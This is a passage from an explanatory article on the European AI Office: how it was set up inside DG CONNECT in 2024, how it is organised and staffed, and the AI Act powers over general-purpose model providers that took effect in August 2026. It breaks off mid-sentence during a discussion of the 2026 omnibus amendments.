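# The European AI Office: its creation inside DG CONNECT in 2024 and its powers over general-purpose AI

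## Why the Commission created the Office, and what the January 2024 Decision says

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies developing general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, under the European Union's AI Act. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, amend and adopt them, and the Commission enforces some of them itself. A college of commissioners, one from each country, leads the Commission politically, and its staff work in departments called directorates-general. The AI Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which runs digital policy. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares DG CONNECT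 to a national ministry.

The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, when the AI Act was still a draft. Its powers over model developers took effect only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

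### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023), then the commissioner responsible for DG CONNECT, said the Act would ban a few uses, such as real-time facial recognition (with exemptions), set requirements for high-risk uses, including some in policing, workplaces and education, and add no new barriers for low-risk uses. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

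General-purpose AI models are hard to fit into a law that regulates AI by its use. The law firm Steptoe describes them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however they reach the market. A downstream provider, a company that builds its own product on such a model, may turn it into a homework tutor or a tool for screening job applicants, and the model's developer may never learn which.

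When the Commission wrote its proposal, hardly anyone outside the field used general-purpose AI models. By 2023 many people did, and the legislators added rules for these models in two tiers. Every provider must meet some transparency requirements, including giving information to downstream providers. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also manage those risks, monitor serious incidents, evaluate the models and subject them to adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. France and Germany had wanted much lighter rules. In November 2023 they proposed a single category of model under self-regulation, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in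 the EU AI Act*. "Foundation model" was the negotiators' earlier term for roughly the same thing.

### From independent body to part of a department

The 2021 proposal left enforcement to national authorities, coordinated by a European AI Board. That same year, *Foundations for the Future* outlined a stronger body, an EU AI agency independent of the Commission. The two members of Parliament who steered the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, later proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook* described the proposed office as just short of a new EU agency. DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed the plan on behalf of small technology firms.

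Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Its amendments, published the following January (European Parliament, 2024), would have made the Office "an independent body of the Union" with its seat in Brussels. A management board would have adopted the Office's budget and appointed its executive director. Each national supervisory authority would have had one vote on the board, and the Commission would have sat on it without a vote.

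That body would have been independent but rather weak. Its tasks were to issue opinions and recommendations, mediate between national authorities, coordinate their joint investigations and hold regular talks with the developers of foundation models. National authorities would have kept the power to impose fines. Parliament seems to have doubted whether this was enough, since it added that the EU should consider a full AI agency if the Office proved insufficient.

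The negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, known as trilogues, took a different direction. *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (Fleming-Jones, 2023) reports that a co-rapporteur named governance as one of the three main obstacles left in October 2023. Parliament's negotiators opposed financing the Office through a management fee, according to Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023). On 7 November Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation model developers, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission could also have required access to the model itself, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Three weeks later a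 presidency note by the Council of the EU (2023) still listed governance and foundation models among twelve topics for the final round.

That round lasted 37 hours and ended on 8 December 2023. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that already check whether products on sale are safe, kept supervision of most AI systems. The Commission became responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and Breton announced that the new Office would be set up "in my services".

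This split probably arose because high-risk AI systems usually belong to sectors that national authorities already inspect, such as toys or banking, while a general-purpose model reaches all 27 countries and ends up in thousands of products. If each country supervised these models, 27 authorities would examine the same model, and each would need specialists who are hard to find. The EU's data protection law had also set a bad precedent. It gives the lead role to the country where a company has its European headquarters, and Novelli and colleagues cite the disputes over how the Irish authority handled big technology firms. National governments have since defended their share of enforcement. When the Commission later sought to move more of it into the AI Office, Italy, Germany and others objected that this would undermine their regulators, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Can EU plans to centralize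 AI law enforcement endure pushback*.

Euractiv's *EU Commission readies establishment of AI Office* (2024) described the result as a downsizing, from nearly an agency to a part of the Commission. The independent Office that Parliament proposed would have had higher status but no power to fine anyone. The Office that was created seems better placed on enforcement because it works for the Commission, which can impose fines.

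### The Decision, article by article

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* has nine short articles. Article 1 makes the Office part of the administrative structure of DG CONNECT. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, which use that term for bodies that perform cross-cutting tasks for the Commission or for several EU institutions.

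Article 2 gives the Office the job of implementing and enforcing the AI Act, along with four other tasks: contributing to the EU's approach to international AI initiatives, fostering policies for reaping the benefits of AI, monitoring markets and technologies, and supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. The last task includes supporting the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, and working with start-ups.

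The detail is in Article 3. For general-purpose models the Office is to

- develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what models can do, above all very large ones with systemic risks;
- monitor how the rules apply, particularly where one company develops both the model and the system built on it;
- watch for unforeseen risks, and respond to alerts from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts;
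- investigate possible infringements, by collecting complaints, conducting evaluations and assisting in the preparation of Commission decisions.

The Office must also coordinate this work with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which covers the risks of online platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of the largest digital companies. For banned practices and high-risk systems, it has a supporting role, mostly helping national authorities share information.

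The rest of Article 3 covers routine administrative work. The Office's staff help draft guidelines, requests for technical standards and the secondary rules that the Commission may adopt under the Act. They also encourage the drawing up of codes of practice, advise on regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which companies test new systems), and provide the secretariat of the AI Board, a body of member state representatives that negotiators kept in the Act.

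Articles 4 to 7 set out whom the Office works with. Under Article 4, it sets up forums for model providers and for the open-source community, and regularly consults scientists, civil society and others. Article 5 covers the rest of the Commission, notably the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, its in-house centre for studying algorithms, which is to help test models. Article 6 covers other EU bodies and agencies, and Article 7 covers foreign governments and international organisations, to which the Office is to promote the EU's approach.

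Article 8 covers the Office's funding and staff, and provides no new money. The Office's officials are DG CONNECT staff who already do the work or whom the department redeploys. External staff, such as contract agents, are paid from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology. Operating costs come from the part of that programme reserved for AI. Euractiv had reported, based on a draft, that the Office would have a separate budget line, but the adopted text does not mention one.

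*Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) cites minutes of a meeting at which Denmark, Finland, Sweden and other member states asked how the Commission would redistribute the funds and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The plan was for about 100 staff, 20 transferred from inside the Commission and 80 recruited elsewhere. The Commission replied that it was not counting on additional financing in the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027.

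The Decision took effect on 21 February 2024, under Article 9. Parliament and Council had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the Decision calls it the "forthcoming Regulation" throughout. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the Commission said the Decision was urgent because preparations for the Act had to start as soon as possible, and noted that it might revise the Decision once the Act was law. The Commission could act this early because it needs no vote in Parliament or Council to organise its own departments. Kroet reported that France was uneasy about the timing because the legislators had no official deal on the Act's text yet. The Office had no law to apply for its first five months, until the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

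### What the Office did not receive

The Office prepares decisions for the Commission to take. The January 2024 Decision did not make it a separate agency or give it the power to fine. *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) calls the Office an "emanation" of the Commission, and the final Act supports this description by defining any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. A company that contests a fine in court therefore does so against the Commission.

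The Office is also subject to DG CONNECT's annual management plan, which, as Novelli and colleagues note, steers its strategy and resources. They found no provision in the Decision or the Act on the Office's composition or on how much operational freedom it has. They also point out that the Act obliges member states to give their national authorities adequate money, technology and expert staff, but contains no equivalent obligation towards the Office, although the Office has the most technically demanding models to supervise.

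### The dispute over promotion and independence

One objection to this design is that Article 2 requires the Office both to speed up the spread of AI in Europe and to investigate the companies whose models drive that spread. Restricting a model would serve the second task but hinder the first. Even managers acting in good faith would face this conflict, because they divide limited staff between the two tasks and their operating money comes from a programme meant to promote AI. The Commission also linked the Office to promoting AI when it announced it alongside privileged access to supercomputers for start-ups, as Eunews reported. Novelli and colleagues imagine a healthcare system that handles sensitive patient data, where the AI Office might stress the system's contribution to medicine while the EU's data protection board insists on privacy rules.

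The objection is reasonable, but moving the Office out of the Commission would not have removed the problem, because Parliament's independent version was also meant "to increase the uptake" of AI. Under that version, a board of national regulators would have settled conflicts between the two aims, instead of a director-general and a commissioner.

That difference matters more for the second objection, that a regulator inside a political executive cannot be independent. The commissioners who would approve a fine against an American developer also conduct the EU's trade relations with the United States. The Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act* warned in December 2024 that the EU might struggle to enforce its technology laws dispassionately if Washington threatened to retaliate. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting from September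 2026 that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. A government can legitimately weigh such harm, but doing so is awkward when it also supervises the companies involved. The Commission can also change which models count as posing systemic risk, and the Office helps to draft those changes, so the same people help to write and enforce the rules.

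Novelli and colleagues see the attraction of a separate agency on the model of the European Medicines Agency, with its own binding powers and some distance from the Commission's political agenda. They also worry about secrecy inside the Commission, where officials can withhold documents to protect commercial interests. An agency might have changed little in that respect, since Parliament's draft placed its Office under the same access-to-documents law. They warn that an agency can also become isolated, or drift away from EU policy with little democratic control. They cite research finding that EU agencies mostly deal with their "parent" directorate-general anyway, which suggests that formal independence brings less actual independence than its advocates hope. They prefer a hybrid, in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies at arm's length.

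The best argument in early 2024 for setting up the Office inside DG CONNECT, rather than as a separate agency, was speed. The Office existed four weeks after the Decision. An agency would have needed its own legal basis, a board, a director and a recruitment drive as the Act's first deadlines approached. DG CONNECT also had the people who had written the proposal and followed it through the negotiations. The argument from speed weakens with time, however, and the Commission left itself room to revise the Decision.

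Coordination with the other digital laws is a more lasting advantage. According to Kroet, DG CONNECT was already building a team of more than 100 to enforce the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and the same companies increasingly fall under several of these laws. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, while its underlying model falls under the AI Act. But being in the same department does not guarantee that the teams will work together. In 2026, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface still saw the main gap as institutional, and recommended that the Digital Services Act team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

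## How the Office was organised and staffed, 2024 to 2026

On 29 May 2024, three months after the Decision took effect, the Commission named Lucilla Sioli head of the AI Office and announced its structure. Sioli had been an EU official since 1997 and was already DG CONNECT's director for AI and digital industry. The Office would have five units and two advisers from 16 June, as Kroet reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. This was sooner than Sioli had predicted.

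### A directorate with a new name

The reorganisation mostly gave new titles to people who already worked on AI. DG CONNECT's Directorate A became the AI Office, with units A1 to A5, according to the law firm CMS (2024). Kilian Gross, who had been in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy in DG CONNECT, took over the new regulation unit, as Agence Europe reported in *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). None of the new units has "digital industry", the other half of Sioli's old title, in its name.

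The Office seems to have gained a sixth unit by transfer from elsewhere in the department. In May 2025 the European Union's official staff directory, *EUWhoiswho* (2025), listed five units in the Office, and Saila Rinne ran a unit for e-health and ageing in the directorate responsible for cybersecurity. In the edition that the European Union (2025) published that November, the e-health unit was gone, and Rinne headed a unit of the Office called AI in Health and Life Sciences, with the same telephone number.

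According to the November directory, Sioli reported to Thomas Skordas, one of three deputy directors-general. Skordas reported to Roberto Viola, the director-general, who reported to the commissioner. Another deputy, Renate Nikolay, oversaw the directorates that enforce the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. A disagreement between those directorates and the AI Office would have had to go up to Viola to reach someone in charge of both, which may help explain why outside researchers still see a gap between them.

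### What the units do

Four of the six units mainly promote AI. Excellence in AI and Robotics (A1) supports research and development, and AI Innovation and Policy Coordination (A4) coordinates innovation policy. AI for Societal Good (A5) works on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. Rinne's unit (A6) covers health. The Office also coordinates the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which includes 13 "AI Factories" to supply computing power, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

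Regulation and Compliance (A2) is the Office's legal unit. It coordinates how the 27 EU countries apply the AI Act, works with national authorities and contributes to investigations of possible infringements. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) called it the most important unit. Its importance in the first months probably came from the drafting work. CMS counted more than 80 guidelines, codes and pieces of secondary law that the Office had to help the Commission prepare.

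AI Safety (A3), the technical unit, oversees the evaluation and testing of general-purpose models, particularly those with systemic risks, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). Its first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, later recruits included Simon Möller, who had worked at Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.

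A case against a provider would need both units. If the Office suspected that a company had understated how well its model can break into computer systems, staff in A3 would decide what to test, run the evaluation or check the company's own, and write up what the model can do. Lawyers in A2 would probably work out which duty the company may have breached, draft the request for information and deal with the company's objections. The draft decision would then go through Sioli and the director-general to the commissioners. The two units would have to work together from the start, because the lawyers need to know which tests matter before they can ask for the right documents.

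### Who runs it

The Commission had a head for A2 from the first day but took 18 months to appoint one for A3. According to Table.Media, the news service Contexte reported in June 2024 that Dragoș Tudorache, who had argued in Parliament for an independent Office, would take over A3. He never took up the post. Both 2025 directories list Sioli as acting head of the unit, so she ran the Office's model testing directly while also managing all of its promotion work.

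The Commission finally chose Matthieu Delescluse to head A3 in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He had worked in digital policy for two decades, most recently as acting head of DG CONNECT's unit for research strategy and programme coordination. Technical judgement in A3 therefore probably rests mostly with his specialists and the Office's lead scientific adviser.

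The adviser's post stayed empty even longer. According to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser leads the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the whole Office and focuses on testing models with A3. The Commission first looked for a candidate among its own staff (MLex, *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*). Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the credentials, and that technical experts would be reluctant to join an Office without a well-qualified scientist in charge. The Commission then took applications until December 2024 and received dozens, but the post was still vacant in May 2025.

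Alessandro Abate, professor of verification and control at Oxford, became the Office's Lead Scientific Advisor in 2026, as its enforcement powers were taking effect. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which broadly means checking that systems with some randomness behave as they should. Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted an outside scientist in the role and expected the adviser to influence whom the Office hired, but it had already hired most of its staff by the time Abate was appointed.

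The other adviser, Juha Heikkilä, handles international affairs. The table gives the most recent holder of each post and the date of the evidence. The entry for Gross comes from EU Matrix, a private listing of EU officials.

| Post | Holder | Evidence from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of the Office | Lucilla Sioli | November 2025 |
| A1, Excellence in AI and Robotics | Cécile Huet | November 2025 |
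| A2, Regulation and Compliance | Kilian Gross | April 2026 |
| A3, AI Safety | Matthieu Delescluse | December 2025 |
| A4, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Małgorzata Nikowska | November 2025 |
| A5, AI for Societal Good | Martin Bailey | November 2025 |
| A6, AI in Health and Life Sciences | Saila Rinne | November 2025 |
| Lead scientific adviser | Alessandro Abate | 2026 |
| Adviser for international affairs | Juha Heikkilä | November 2025 |

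Some of these entries may be out of date. When Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment, he added that a recent departure would lead to further changes in the Office's leadership.

### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the Office to have 140 staff. About 60 already worked at the Commission, in line with the Decision's rule that DG CONNECT would redeploy its own officials, and the Commission still had to recruit about 80. The earlier plan for 100 people also included about 80 new recruits, so the increase to 140 came from counting more existing staff.

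The Office grew more slowly than planned. Two hiring rounds in March and July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, according to Transformer. In mid-2025, a year after the launch, the Office had more than 100 staff across six units, while the plan had been for 140 across only five. In autumn 2025 Transformer reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed "more than 125" in May 2026.

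Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a higher figure in a 2026 reply to a member of Parliament: more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office…*). The Office had thus reached the size announced in May 2024 within about two years, shortly before it gained its powers over providers.

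On 28 July 2026, however, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. This is almost certainly also A3, since model evaluation is A3's job. The gap of a few people could come from different counting dates, vacant posts, or leaving out managers and assistants. According to Uuk, the New York Times gave a figure of about 40 for the safety unit in September, so A3 probably had between 36 and the low forties in the summer of 2026. The 36 people are not everyone who enforces the rules, as the title suggests, because the figure leaves out the lawyers in A2.

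That same week, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the Commission was expanding the Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. If all 38 had been new arrivals in A3, the unit would have nearly doubled, and the figure of about 40 in September would be too low. The 38 people may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the number may have been another count of the existing team.

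### Why hiring was difficult

The most obvious problem was pay. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to offer more to the few people they most need. The Office's overall funding was also limited; the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, put it at €46.5 million.

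Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, told Transformer that the delays were worrying given the deadlines in the law. (His institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

Hiring was also limited by nationality, because Commission staff must be EU citizens and managers were under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any written rule required this balance and thought it more likely that politicians wanted a range of perspectives. Siddhi Pal of interface pointed out that there are few European AI experts, and that many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The UK institute, by contrast, can consider nearly all nationalities for many of its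 technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff left for it in 2025.

These problems made each other worse. A researcher willing to accept lower pay to work on regulation might still have lacked the required nationality or been unable to wait months. The vacancies at the top probably made recruitment harder too, since for most of 2025 an applicant to A3 could not know who would lead the unit or set its scientific direction.

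### The dispute over technical capacity

Virkkunen's reply also defended the Office's expertise. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos. She answered that most of the staff in A3 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. DG CONNECT also has a separate cybersecurity unit and help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She added that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. The Commission has since appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

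This is a reasonable answer for models that can hack, but it is less convincing for the other systemic risks on the Commission's list, which include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and harmful manipulation. ENISA has no special knowledge of those risks, and a cybersecurity background is only partly useful for testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff, more than the whole Office had in 2026. In autumn 2026 he complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and the New York Times reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered it. Neither his complaint nor the report shows that 200 is the right number. A3 does not have to repeat every test that a provider runs, and only a few companies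 develop the most capable models, so 40 good specialists could handle much of its work.

Those specialists' expertise probably matters more than whether there are 40 or 80 of them. Harry Law, a University of Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that setting rules for AI takes people who understand in detail how companies train and deploy models. Checking a provider's safety report takes the same knowledge, because an evaluator has to notice which tests the company left out or ran badly. People who have done this work inside a leading AI company are best placed to spot such gaps, but the Commission's pay scales make them the hardest to hire.

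## The rules and powers that took effect by August 2026

The A2 and A3 units spent the Office's first two years preparing to enforce rules that mostly did not apply yet. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and four dates matter for general-purpose AI models:

- On 1 August 2024 the Act entered into force.
- On 2 August 2025 the duties of providers began to apply.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission's powers to enforce those duties took effect.
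- By 2 August 2027 models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply too.

The Future of Life Institute's guide to the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the year between the start of providers' duties and the start of the Office's power to enforce them as an adjustment period for providers. During that year the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office was still filling its top technical posts and probably needed the year as much as the companies did. But until the year ended, a provider could neglect its duties without any immediate risk of a fine.

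The extra time for older models has a limited effect because leading developers release new models several times a year, and each new model must comply from the day it reaches the EU market.

### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, wherever the company is based. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the Office on request. It must tell downstream providers enough about the model's capabilities and limits that they can meet their own duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply documentation to the Office or to downstream providers unless the model poses systemic risk.

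Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would reach that number in about 11.6 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

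This threshold is useful because a company can calculate the computing power used in training before anyone has tested the model. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold. It lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria.

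### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The Act does not explain in detail how a company should assess a systemic risk or what a good copyright policy contains. The Office left much of this detail to the Code of Practice. In 2024 the Office invited providers, academics, civil society groups and others to contribute to the Code, and nearly 1,000 did. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

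The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and a longer chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. The eighth safety commitment, for example, requires a company to assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk internally: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CONNECT in October 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment and includes a checklist for companies.

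The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal mainly with who has to comply. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most companies that adapt a large model to their own needs use far less than that.

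According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. The first signatories, in summer 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties, while a company that has not signed must show this another way. Under the guidelines, the Office mainly checks whether signatories keep their commitments, and other companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

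But signing the Code does not prove that a company complies. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The Commission now has to publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

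### From monitoring to withdrawal

Under Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, only the Commission can supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. The articles that follow name the Office for some steps and the Commission for others. The two are legally the same, but the wording suggests which steps the Office's staff can take themselves and which need a decision from higher up.

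None of these powers amounts to a licensing system, since a provider does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

The Office monitors compliance under Article 89, which includes checking whether signatories keep to the Code. Downstream providers can also complain if they believe a model's provider has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints two days before its powers took effect (the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)). Downstream providers are well placed to notice missing or misleading documentation because they work with the model every day. But they also depend on the model's provider, so some may be reluctant to report it.

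The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so an alert needs 31 votes on the full panel of 60. The Commission, acting through the Office, may then use its other powers after informing the AI Board, but is not obliged to.

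Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a Commission request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A company's lawyers can answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they supply. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, even if its model complies with every other rule.

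If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. The Commission issues the decision demanding access and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

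Under those rules, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can set a minimum connection speed, which matters because a thorough test may involve many thousands of prompts. It can also make the provider switch off logging. Otherwise the company could see what the testers were looking for and perhaps adjust the model before they finished.

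Outside experts must be independent of the provider. The Commission has to consider any contracts they had with that provider or another one over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and the provider can object to its choice. Using outside experts could ease the staffing problem in A3, although many of the people who know the most about testing advanced models have worked for the companies that develop them.

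Under Article 93, the European Commission can then ask a provider to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can also ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Office may again hold a dialogue first, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

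The Commission's power to demand compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To make a company reduce such a risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It could still fine the company for breaching Article 55, or order it to withdraw the model if this were necessary and appropriate, but a fine is slow and withdrawal is drastic. The Commission's ability to order a company to reduce a risk therefore depends largely on whether A3 can produce an evaluation that will survive a court challenge.

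The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A company might challenge such an order, because the Act asked the Commission only to set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a temporary ban is arguably more than a procedure.

### Procedural rights and fines

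Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's product safety rules. The authority must give reasons for a decision and explain how to challenge it. The company gets at least ten working days to respond before the decision, unless the matter is too urgent.

Companies facing a fine have further safeguards. The Commission can open formal proceedings that may lead to a fine, but it can request information or evaluate a model without opening them first. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for internal documents such as the Commission's own correspondence. They may not share what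 they read with the company.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

The Commission imposes the fine, as the European Commission's *Article 101* makes clear, and must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules for general-purpose models, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a measure under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

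| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The two limits, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that point, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, reaching 7.5% for a company with a turnover of €200 million. To protect small companies, Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, applies the lower of its two limits to them, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep every fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

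Article 99 sets the Act's highest maximum fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for banned practices such as certain uses of facial recognition. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million for a banned AI system, but no more than €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities impose most fines under Article 99, but since the omnibus, the Commission can also impose them for the AI systems it supervises.

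### What the omnibus changed

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over models took effect. It did not change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101. Its main effect on the Office was to give it a larger role in supervising AI systems, the finished products that people use.

Enforcement was already a "hybrid" of national and EU supervision, as *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) described it for the European Parliament's research service. The Office could monitor and supervise a system if the same company had developed both it and its underlying model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*. But the old text did not make this power exclusive, so a national authority could have investigated the same system.

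The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, gives the Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or two companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. This responsibility also covers AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever developed the model. ChatGPT falls under the Office on both grounds.

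National authorities keep everything else, including a recruitment tool that a Spanish company builds on OpenAI's model. They also keep some systems whose developer trained the model itself:

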